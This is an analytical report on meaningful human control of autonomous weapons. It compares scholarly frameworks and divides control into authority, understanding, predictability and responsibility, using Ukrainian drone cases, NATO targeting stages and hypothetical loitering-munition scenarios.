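# Human control of autonomous weapons as four problems: authority, understanding, predictability and responsibility

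## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For decades, navies have had autonomous guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In Ukraine, cheap drones with small onboard computers have brought this autonomy to the front line and, on the evidence of one strike in July 2026, probably into a city. Scholars and officials have argued over autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and they disagree about whether to ban them. Few dispute that humans should keep some control over the use of force, but it is hard to say what that control consists of.

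### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on two functions, selecting and attacking targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, calls "critical". In its 2016 wording, selecting a target includes searching for or detecting it, identifying it and tracking it. Attacking means using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself falls outside the definition as long as a person chooses what it hits.

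Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon's sensors register heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of object to hit. The weapon therefore selects the particular object to strike from the kind the user sent it against. According to the Red Cross, as reported in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike.

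The US Defense Department's 2012 policy directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Unlike the Red Cross wording, it states that this includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

Other official definitions are much narrower. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve official definitions from states and international organisations. The United Kingdom reserved the term for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing machine can do. France wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "do not currently exist". China's 2018 list of basic characteristics included that the device cannot be stopped once it has started. A state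 can renounce weapons defined in this way without giving up anything it is likely to build. The British campaign group Article 36 made this complaint about the UK's position, saying it "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

Taddeo and Blanchard prefer the Red Cross and American definitions because they cover weapons that exist, but note that neither mentions adaptation, a system's ability to change the rules by which it behaves. They also take up the scholar Heather Roff's objection that "select" is unclear unless someone specifies whether it includes detecting the target. Their own definition requires an artificial agent that can, without another agent's direct intervention, change its internal states in pursuit of a goal and "identify, select or attack" a physical target. This excludes landmines, which only react to a trigger. Read literally, the "or" includes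 many weapons that the Red Cross definition excludes, such as drones that steer themselves into a target a pilot has chosen. The two-function definition is more useful for discussing control because it marks the point at which a person stops choosing what to hit. Adaptation also matters, but mainly because it affects whether anyone can predict what the weapon will do.

Two other kinds of military technology are often confused with autonomous weapons. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot watches the video and decides when to strike, sometimes from another continent. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human orders the attack. The best-known examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description. Hindustan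 Times notes that they told the Guardian they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Whichever account of Lavender is correct, decision support is not autonomy under the definitions above. But an officer who approves a list without examining it has in effect let the software select the targets.

### Three weapons

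The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range. It detects and tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and fires on those that meet criteria its operators have set. A sea-skimming missile leaves the crew only seconds, too little time to approve each burst, so they switch the gun to automatic and watch it. The gun then performs both critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. Most people find this tolerable because the gun covers a small volume of air around one ship, and objects that enter it at missile speed are rarely civilian.

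The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. It detects the signals of air-defence radars and dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, but no one chooses the individual radar. Radar signals are distinctive, so the Harpy is good at distinguishing radars from other objects. But the signal doesn't show what is next to the antenna, so the Harpy could not distinguish a radar on a hospital roof from one in a field.

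The third weapon, a Ukrainian drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, does less by itself. Its maker, The Fourth Law, showed it to reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flew the drone by control stick and used the video monitor to select a target, an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself into the car's path. Engineers call this terminal guidance, in which the onboard computer takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. The machine carries out part of the attack, but the Lupynis is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross and American definitions because the pilot still selects the target.

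It is close to being one, though. The company trained its neural network on hours of combat footage, and it already recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The firm's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that it was "not unthinkable" that drones would designate their own targets some years from now.

### What has happened on the battlefield

Terminal guidance is the only undisputed use of machine vision in this war. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they arrive, but a drone that has locked on to its target can finish its attack after losing the link. Hindustan Times reports that both sides now use terminal guidance routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides when to use the technology. Dozens of Ukrainian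 units fly the Lupynis drone. The Fourth Law, which sells a guidance module, claims that the module costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times.

It is much harder to establish whether drones have selected their own targets and killed people by doing so. The strongest case is the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. About six small drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drones to the station and that software had then picked the final aim point, most likely propane tanks.

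Their reasons, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets them out, vary in strength. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them but weaker evidence that the software was choosing targets, because a drone can also follow stored terrain images to a fixed point, and the investigators found terrain images on board. The claim about target selection rests on the drone's unencrypted code, which, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed the kinds of object it had learned to attack. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia minicomputers inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. All the technical findings come from one side in the war. Autonomous selection is the most likely explanation of the strike, but it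 remains unproven.

Investigators cannot settle such cases from the hardware alone. Ukrainian intelligence has reported the same family of Nvidia computers in other Russian weapons, including the V2U attack drone. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the V2U navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the ground. A drone that tracks a target selected by a pilot and a drone that finds its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. The difference is in the software, which investigators usually have to recover from a wreck.

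Ukraine has its own disputed case. In June 2026 the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a single test, two years earlier, in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, attacking whatever they found in a set area. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. That the autonomous drones killed them is therefore an inference from the bodies, and the account comes from the man who supplied the technology. A Ukrainian commander said in the same report that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing drones that select targets independently in Russian-annexed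 Crimea. As of August, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

There is little evidence that the technology is accurate. In December 2026 the analyst Rob Lee told the BBC that Russia was already using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). He still expected Russia to build AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027.

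### The loop and the law

The human's role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop, terms that Human Rights Watch popularised in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can veto. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene after activation. The Lupynis pilot is in the loop, the Phalanx crew is on it, and whoever launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia was out of it.

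Outlook India points out that these are not agreed legal categories. They describe where a person sits in relation to the loop, not whether that person can intervene. A supervisor on the loop has a veto only if the link works and there is time to use it. Even the Lupynis pilot is in the loop only until the drone locks on to its target. If jamming then cuts the signal and a child walks up to the vehicle, nobody can call the drone back. Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish autonomy from control. A machine that needs no human intervention may still be under human control if people have set the conditions of its use well enough.

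Much of the case for human control comes from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and especially from three of its rules.

- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. A drone may strike a tank; it may not strike the ambulance behind it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An army that can destroy one parked lorry only by bringing down the full block of flats beside it must leave the lorry alone.
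- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. A commander who could hit a depot just as well at night, when the market next door is empty, should not hit it at noon.

Both sides accept that an autonomous weapon must comply with this law, but they disagree about whether it can. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that current systems could not analyse their surroundings precisely enough to apply distinction reliably, but that better ones might. Proportionality is harder to delegate because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, and that advantage depends on the wider battle, which the weapon's sensors cannot observe. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon therefore have to make these judgements before it has found its target, and the situation may change before it strikes.

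Some critics would object even to a weapon that complied perfectly with the laws of war, because they believe that a machine violates a person's dignity when it makes the decision to kill them. Better sensors would not answer this objection, and it has kept the demand for human control from becoming purely technical.

### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control," which came to stand for the demand, dates from 2013. That April, Article 36, a group named after the article of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons, published a paper on British policy. The government had given assurances that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group included "meaningful" because "control" alone could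 describe a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts and knows nothing about the target.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. At the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, in 2014, many speakers said that it could be useful, and others that it needed further study. Both reactions make sense, because the phrase was open to opposing readings. A government that wanted a ban could read it as prohibiting any weapon that picks its own targets, while one developing such weapons could say that its training, testing and rules of engagement already provided meaningful control. States could use the phrase without conceding anything, and it shifted the talks from definitions of autonomy, on which they were stuck, to the role of humans, which they could at least discuss.

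The phrase "meaningful human control" is hard to apply for the same reason it was easy to accept. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, as the Ukrainian investigators describe it, someone chose the petrol station and launched the drones. Whether that was meaningful human control depends on which of four problems is meant. The first is authority, or who decides on an attack and can still stop it. A human decided to launch, but after that no one could stop the attack. The second is understanding, which here means whether the launch crew knew what the software would treat as a target or who was near the tanks. The third is predictability, or whether anyone could have said beforehand, within stated limits, where the drone would strike, and this one seems to have missed. The fourth is responsibility, or who can justly be held responsible for the three deaths.

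A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A supervisor can have a working stop button but no idea what the machine has detected, and a weapon can behave exactly as its testers expected when nobody can recall it. Weapons designers and military lawyers can check very little against a single phrase that covers all these questions, and writers on the subject soon began dividing it into parts, though they have not agreed on how many.

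## How the control question has been divided

Published accounts divide meaningful human control into two to five parts. None of the main accounts uses exactly the headings authority, understanding, predictability and responsibility, but all four recur across them under various names. The accounts also differ on whether a human must be able to stop an attack already under way, and on whether responsibility is part of control or a result of it.

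### Lists for diplomats and lawyers

The closest match to these four problems is in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for delegates to the 2016 UN meeting in Geneva. Moyes ran Article 36, the group that had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" three years earlier. Roff and Moyes start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that merely pressing "fire" when prompted is not enough control, as Article 36 had already argued. They then identify four elements that strengthen human control over any technology.

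The first element is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. It should behave as expected within understood limits, degrade gracefully when it malfunctions, and let its operator find out the goals and reasoning behind an action. The second is accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context in which it will operate. The third is timely human action and the capacity to intervene in time, so someone has to launch the weapon while the information behind the launch is still current. The fourth is accountability, which falls mainly on the people whose actions tie the system together most directly, but also on the organisations that produce it.

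Roff and Moyes's elements fit the four problems well but not exactly. Transparency belongs with understanding, though it partly overlaps with predictability. The intervention element is also weaker than it looks. Because some systems run faster than people can react, Roff and Moyes allow intervention by "another system, process, or human". A munition with a second onboard computer that can abort its dive would meet that requirement. The second computer may be good engineering, but it gives no person authority over the attack.

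They offered the list as a set of working tools and said it was neither definitive nor exhaustive. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding mixed units of soldiers and machines, still repeats it almost unchanged as the framework of meaningful human control.

A year before the Geneva briefing, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) had used a different method to produce a shorter list in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Working for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, they studied what advocates of the phrase had said and how soldiers control existing weapons. They found that meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and proper design, testing and training make their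 control effective.

Horowitz and Scharre insist that any usable definition of meaningful control must fit existing practice. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and processors report, and leaves computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre hold that this pilot has meaningful control, so the components in their definition do not explicitly require that anyone be able to call the missile back.

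Responsibility is a reason for having the components, and is not one of them either. On their account, three worries lie behind the demand for control: that a weapon will malfunction and hit the wrong target with no one accountable, that humans will lose moral responsibility for judgements only they should make, and that armies will field weapons they cannot control safely. A commander who decides consciously and with enough information remains accountable, so accountability follows from the components. Roff and Moyes instead treat accountability as a separate component, and point out that it also influences conduct beforehand, because people who expect to face consequences have a reason to act properly.

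Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini derive the parts of human control from the objections to autonomous weapons. The law of war calls for a "fail-safe actor", a human who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians. Criminal law calls for an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held criminally responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. The argument from dignity calls for a "moral agency enactor", so that a person, not a machine, decides whether someone dies.

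The roles in this scheme depend on understanding and predictability, which are not roles themselves. A fail-safe actor who cannot see the target is ineffective, and a commander can fairly argue that nobody could have foreseen a bizarre perceptual error. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for all weapons. Supervision with a veto might be enough for a gun that shoots down only missiles, but a human should by default choose each target for a munition that loiters or relies on learned decision-making.

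The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross organised their joint study, SIPRI (2020), around the questions of who, what, when and how. "When" concerns the use of the weapon, and "how" concerns the type and degree of control needed in practice. These questions are compatible with the four problems and can be asked about each one. For example, one can ask about the understanding problem whether an operator must know about nearby civilians at launch or at impact.

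### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical account sets two conditions, and neither explicitly requires a way to stop the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see that someone outside needs help but be unable to go, so the mechanism is not responsive enough. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's, so the mechanism is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which its designers and users act, and apply both conditions to the whole mechanism.

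Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the logic they borrow from Robert Nozick, who defined knowledge partly by what a person would believe if the facts were different. Let P stand for "children are present at the target". A system tracks P when two conditionals hold:

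- If P were false, the system would not report children.
- If P were true, the system would report them.

A good record on past cases is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track, a weapon must both register that children have arrived and change its behaviour as its commander's reasons for attacking change.

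Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react morally to them for what the system does. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Knowledge and acceptance of responsibility are both present in the chain, but no one person has both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

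They use this condition against the scholar Roorda, who argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even with no operator involved in the attack itself. They agree that commanders can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that commanders could judge everything the procedures would require them to. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, listed six matters a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular battlespace and whether the enemy could take over its software.

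The account surprisingly implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway for military advantage, has it under meaningful human control. The attack is a crime for which she is clearly responsible. Control in this sense ensures that the use of force can be attributed to someone but does not make it lawful, and many who demand control want both.

Tracing combines understanding with responsibility. Tracking comes closest to predictability, but a weapon can have one without the other. A landmine is highly predictable but tracks almost nothing that matters, since it goes off whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

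### Newer divisions

Some recent work turns the parts into a score. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, rate cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: how well the deploying state understands the system (U), can predict its actions (P) and can override them (O), how much time it has to intervene (T), and whether an outside body can audit what happened (A). The total is a weighted average:

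Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

A system's total score must reach a threshold that rises with the probability that its target is civilian. At a probability of 0.85, the threshold is 0.875. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are illustrative, so the totals mean little in themselves, but the arithmetic shows how a system can pass despite a serious weakness. A system with full marks on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, would total 0.88 and pass, even though its override score is far below the level assumed in the threshold. A system with full marks elsewhere and no audit log would total 0.90 and also pass. If the parts of control are distinct, strength in one should not make up for the absence of another. Nayak and colleagues discuss the override example themselves, and because of it they require a check on each dimension as well as on the total.

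They also match their dimensions to the older accounts, with Understand and Predict corresponding to tracking, Audit to tracing, and Override and Time to the chance to intervene that Roff and Moyes require. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put human understanding under tracing, so even authors who draw on the same account sort its parts differently.

According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, a human in the loop matters only if that person can understand the system, monitor it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and bear responsibility for the outcome. This list resembles the four problems in this report but omits predictability. The omission is understandable if the person is a supervisor watching a screen, but someone who must decide in the morning whether to launch a weapon needs to know what it is likely to do that afternoon.

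| Division | Authority | Understanding | Predictability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Timely action and intervention | Transparent technology, accurate information | Predictable and reliable technology | Accountability |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Conscious decision to use the weapon; no explicit power to stop it | Sufficient information, training | Design and testing | A purpose of control, not a component |
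| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fail-safe and moral-agency roles | Implied | Implied | Accountability role |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No stop button required | Tracing | Tracking, in part | Tracing |
| Nayak and colleagues | Override, time | Understand | Predict | Audit, in part |
| *Beyond Killer Robots* | Stepping in | Understanding, monitoring | Absent | Bearing responsibility |

Every division in the table includes responsibility, even if only as a purpose. The divisions differ most on authority, which ranges from an explicit power to intervene to a single decision made before launch.

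Armed forces had separated some of these problems long before autonomous weapons existed. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) quote in *Meaningful Human Command*, lists a commander's responsibility, authority and accountability as three different things. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "control" with "command", because they think control implies managing a machine's every move. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as the old phrase.

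### The four problems defined

The authority problem concerns who decides to attack and whether a human can in practice withhold or stop the attack. A veto that exists only on paper, or that jamming has cut off, does not provide this control. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, but they choose where it will land, and little changes during its short flight. An autonomous munition may find its target forty minutes after launch, so anyone who wants to spare that target must be able to communicate with the munition in flight.

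The understanding problem is whether the people who order the launch and those who supervise the weapon know enough about the system and the situation to judge its use. An engineer's knowledge helps only if it reaches them. They need to know what the sensors respond to, what the sensors miss, and who is likely to be near the target.

The predictability problem is whether anyone can foresee the system's behaviour and effects, within stated limits, before using it. The limits are needed because nobody can say in advance exactly which radar an autonomous munition will find. A useful forecast might be that it will attack only radars of one type, inside a given area, and that no more than one attack in a hundred will hit something else. The Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* distinguishes predictability, which is how a system will perform in a particular circumstance,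 from reliability, which is how often it fails. A weapon that hardly ever fails on a test range may still be unpredictable in a city.

The same Red Cross publication describes a narrow sense of predictability, which is knowing how the system carries out its task. That is closer to understanding as defined here. But predictability concerns the weapon in given conditions and can be established by testers, whereas understanding concerns what the weapon's users know.

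The responsibility problem is whether one can justly hold some human or institution answerable for the harm the weapon does. "Justly" matters because an army can always name an officer to take the blame, even one who could neither have known of the danger nor prevented it. Blaming such an officer is unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may have difficulty enforcing that blame. The problem covers institutions because a state may owe compensation for a death even when no individual is guilty. Philosophers distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, all of which fall within this problem.

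### One munition, four failures

A hypothetical case shows how far the problems can be separated. A commander knows that an enemy air-defence radar is somewhere in a 20-by-20-kilometre area of farmland, and sends a loitering munition to find it within an hour. Like the Harpy, the munition searches for radar signals. When it detects one, it sends its operator the position and a camera image. The operator then has sixty seconds to call it off before it dives. The crew know what the seeker cannot detect, and they have maps and recent surveillance of the farms.

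Testers have flown the munition over similar country. They forecast that it will stay in the area, that at most one attack in a hundred will hit something other than a radar, and that the chance of a civilian vehicle being within the blast is about one in fifty. The commander has signed the order, and the system logs everything. All four conditions hold in this example, which can now be changed to make each one fail in turn.

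In the authority variant, jamming cuts the link to the munition ten minutes after launch, as the commander expected, and the munition continues on its own. The crew can still watch through a reconnaissance drone on a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Half an hour later, they see the munition turn towards the radar, which has a minibus with a flat tyre beside it. They know what is about to happen, but nobody can stop it. The forecast allowed for this outcome, and the commander can fairly be held responsible because she launched knowing she would lose the link.

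In the understanding variant, the link works. The crew received the munition that morning, and their screen shows only the words "target confirmed" and a grid reference. According to the test report, the munition will attack a radar wherever it stands. The report also includes an estimate of how often the enemy places radars beside civilian buildings. The commander received the report but did not read it. This radar is in a schoolyard. The operator has sixty seconds and a working abort button, but knows of no reason to press it. The weapon does what the testers forecast, and the commander is answerable because she could easily have known the risk.

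Predictability can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the manufacturer has given the munition new software that also looks for radars by camera, so it can find those that are switched off. Testers have flown this version only over desert, so nobody can say how often it will mistake farm machinery for a radar in a snowy field. The commander and crew know this, and the operator gets a clear picture of every proposed target and time to reject it. The commander knowingly took that risk and has to answer for any mistake that gets through.

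Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, supports that last step by arguing that unpredictability does not by itself remove moral responsibility. Leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable are responsible for the bad outcomes of deploying it, and its designers, makers and operators may share that responsibility.

The responsibility variant is the hardest to construct. Suppose three allied armies fly the same type of munition over the area from a shared control room. Each crew can call off its own munition and knows the weapon and the ground, and the testers' forecast holds. But the control room keeps no log, and the munitions carry no national markings. One munition destroys the radar while farmhands are repairing a pump beside it. An operator could plainly see them and should have stopped the attack. Someone did wrong, but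 nobody can establish afterwards whose munition it was, so a court could not justly punish any one crew or make any one state pay.

### Where the separation is imperfect

Even this variant is open to challenge, because one could hold all three states jointly responsible for running a control room without a log, and then someone can answer for the deaths. A person who could have stopped an attack, knew what it would hit and could foresee the consequences is normally morally responsible for letting it happen. In this variant, responsibility was the only part of control to fail, and it failed only because the records were missing. Horowitz and Scharre therefore have a point when they treat accountability as a result of the other parts of control. The separate problem that remains is largely institutional, and concerns who keeps the records, who assigns the duties and who has the power to call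 people to account.

Responsibility is also less robust than the other variants suggest. In each of them the commander remained responsible because she knew about the defect, or should have. If no one could have foreseen the jamming, or the manufacturer had falsified the test results, the case for blaming her would be much weaker. One might then blame the manufacturer, but where no one else is at fault, a failure of authority or predictability can become a failure of responsibility too. The Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* explains the connection by describing predictability and reliability as ways of linking human intent to the eventual consequences of an attack.

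Understanding and predictability are also hard to separate. In the snowy field, the crew understood their weapon only to the extent that they knew nobody could vouch for it. A stricter judge would say that they did not know enough to use it, so both conditions failed. Predictability also depends on understanding. Roff and Moyes point out that predicting outcomes requires understanding or controlling the context in which the technology will work. The schoolyard case separates the two conditions more clearly, because a weapon can be thoroughly tested and still be used by people who know nothing about it.

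A single cause can also produce several failures at once. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes software that wrongly flags a person as armed, for reasons its users might not have been able to predict. When the software only advises, a human looks at the video, sees no weapon and disregards the flag. If an army puts the same software in an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, the mistake leads to an attack that nobody foresaw or can stop. Opacity, the inability to see how the system gets from inputs to outputs, has damaged understanding and predictability, and the lack of a radio link has removed the human authority that would have prevented the attack.

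Such connections can help the person planning an attack, though some critics conclude from them that control should not be divided at all. Miller treats control as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as the weapon's reach, its explosive power and how near civilians are. A commander who cuts the search area from 20 by 20 kilometres to 2 by 2, and the time from an hour to five minutes, leaves the munition a hundredth of the ground to search and far less time for anything to change. Its behaviour is then easier to predict, and the crew have fewer farms to know about and are less likely to need to call it back.

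## Authority: who decides on an attack and who can stop it

Formal authority over an attack is the right to approve it, forbid it or call it off, which orders and rules of engagement assign to particular people. Effective authority is the ability to use that right in practice. It requires enough time before the weapon strikes, a communication link that reaches the weapon, and the means to decide and act, such as a picture of the target and an abort command that works. A colonel whose munition has flown out of radio range keeps her formal authority over it but can no longer exercise it. Conversely, a technician at a control station may be able to abort any attack but have orders to leave that decision to the colonel.

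A rule can create formal authority. US policy, for example, requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. But a rule alone cannot create effective authority, which depends on distances, radio signals and the number of people on duty.

### The stages of an attack

Many people make decisions about an attack before a weapon is fired. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how this works in NATO, drawing on targeting courses, exercises, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Before the military process starts, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states, has to decide that an intervention is necessary. It sets political objectives and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The military process then has six phases, which can overlap and feed back into each other.

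| Phase | Who decides | What they can still change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The joint force commander, within the Council's limits | The aims of the campaign and the limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff and advisers propose; the commander approves | Any target on the list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners who match weapons to targets and estimate civilian damage | The choice of weapon and the precautions |
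| 4. Decision and assignment | The joint force commander | The final approval, and which forces attack |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | The commander of the assigned force, then the crew | The timing, the approach and the release of the weapon |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts and commanders | Later attacks only |

During execution, the crew work through a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Ekelhof on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), follows an F-16 pilot through this cycle. The pilot carries satellite-guided bombs to a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian damage, the recommended weapons, an aim point and the weather forecast.

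To find the target, the pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot would normally fix the target by identifying it with the aircraft's sensors, but this pilot cannot see through the cloud and trusts that others have checked. Tracking is trivial because the compound does not move. On the ground, lawyers, intelligence staff and the commander have already settled the legal questions that the targeting step raises. Once the aircraft is in range, its computer suggests when to release the bomb and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb steers itself to the coordinates. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report that the bomb hit, but not what effect it had.

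This pilot can refuse to press the switch and, where the risk to civilians is low, may also strike without asking headquarters again. The pilot therefore has effective authority over the release, but little information on which to base a refusal. The people who knew most about the compound used their authority long before take-off. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the whole cycle, and that looking for it only between one operator and one weapon misses most of it.

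An autonomous weapon moves one of these decisions, the choice of target, to a later phase. In the F-16 mission, people chose a particular compound in phase 2. With a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy, the software makes the equivalent choice in phase 5, when there may be no human left in the cycle. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the joint study by the Stockholm institute and the Red Cross, therefore holds that human involvement in the earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

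Planning also takes time that forces at war don't always have. Analysing an enemy's air defences or fuel supply as a system can take months. According to Ekelhof, NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, forces mostly react to targets as they appear, and a pilot may receive too little information to know what type of target it is. People then make the decisions in phases 2 to 4 in a hurry, just as the fighting spreads.

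Self-defence involves no elaborate process. Some aircraft automatically release flares and other decoys when their electronics detect a threat, and the crew only has to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission.

### Approval and veto

The most direct way to keep authority over an attack is to require a person to approve it. Boulanin and colleagues describe robotic sentry guns that detect a target by themselves, then pass control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire. A weapon that needs approval for every attack is no longer autonomous under the Red Cross definition. Requiring approval can also slow the response, because human decision-making can be slower than the machine's, according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. It also fails when the weapon cannot communicate with its operator.

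Under a supervised veto, the weapon attacks unless a human stops it. This arrangement differs from required approval only when the human does nothing, perhaps because she is busy, unsure or cut off. The weapon then attacks, whereas one that needed her approval would hold its fire.

In an illustrative example, a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The missile will reach the ship in 50 seconds. The defensive system needs 20 seconds to track it and 10 seconds to intercept it, so once tracking is complete, an operator has at most 20 seconds to decide whether to veto the interception.

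15,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 50 seconds until impact

50 − 20 − 10 = 20 seconds for a human

The missile is 9 kilometres away when tracking is complete and 3 kilometres away when interception has to begin, which gives an officer 20 seconds to decide. That may be enough to check the object's speed and course, see whether it is sending a friendly identification signal, and stop the gun if something looks wrong. But if the radar first detects the missile at 9 kilometres, the machine needs all of the remaining 30 seconds, and the officer has no time to decide. If four missiles arrive together and one officer has to judge each in turn, she has five seconds for each.

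Miller classifies supervised weapons by what the supervisor can do in practice. In the easiest case, the supervisor has enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable judgement about every attack. Against a large number of aircraft, nobody can judge each one, but a commander can still stop the whole response before it begins or while it is under way. Miller thinks this level of control can be acceptable where no civilians are present, and holds the supervisor responsible for failing to stop the response when she should.

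Miller's hardest case is a single attacker that will kill a great many civilians if it gets through, with other civilians close to where the weapon would strike it. The supervisor has formal authority and could physically press the override, but she has no effective authority because she has no time to reach a reliable judgement first. Miller allows that a commander might still be justified in using such a weapon. If so, the commander's decision to deploy it is the human decision that matters, and the override adds almost no human control.

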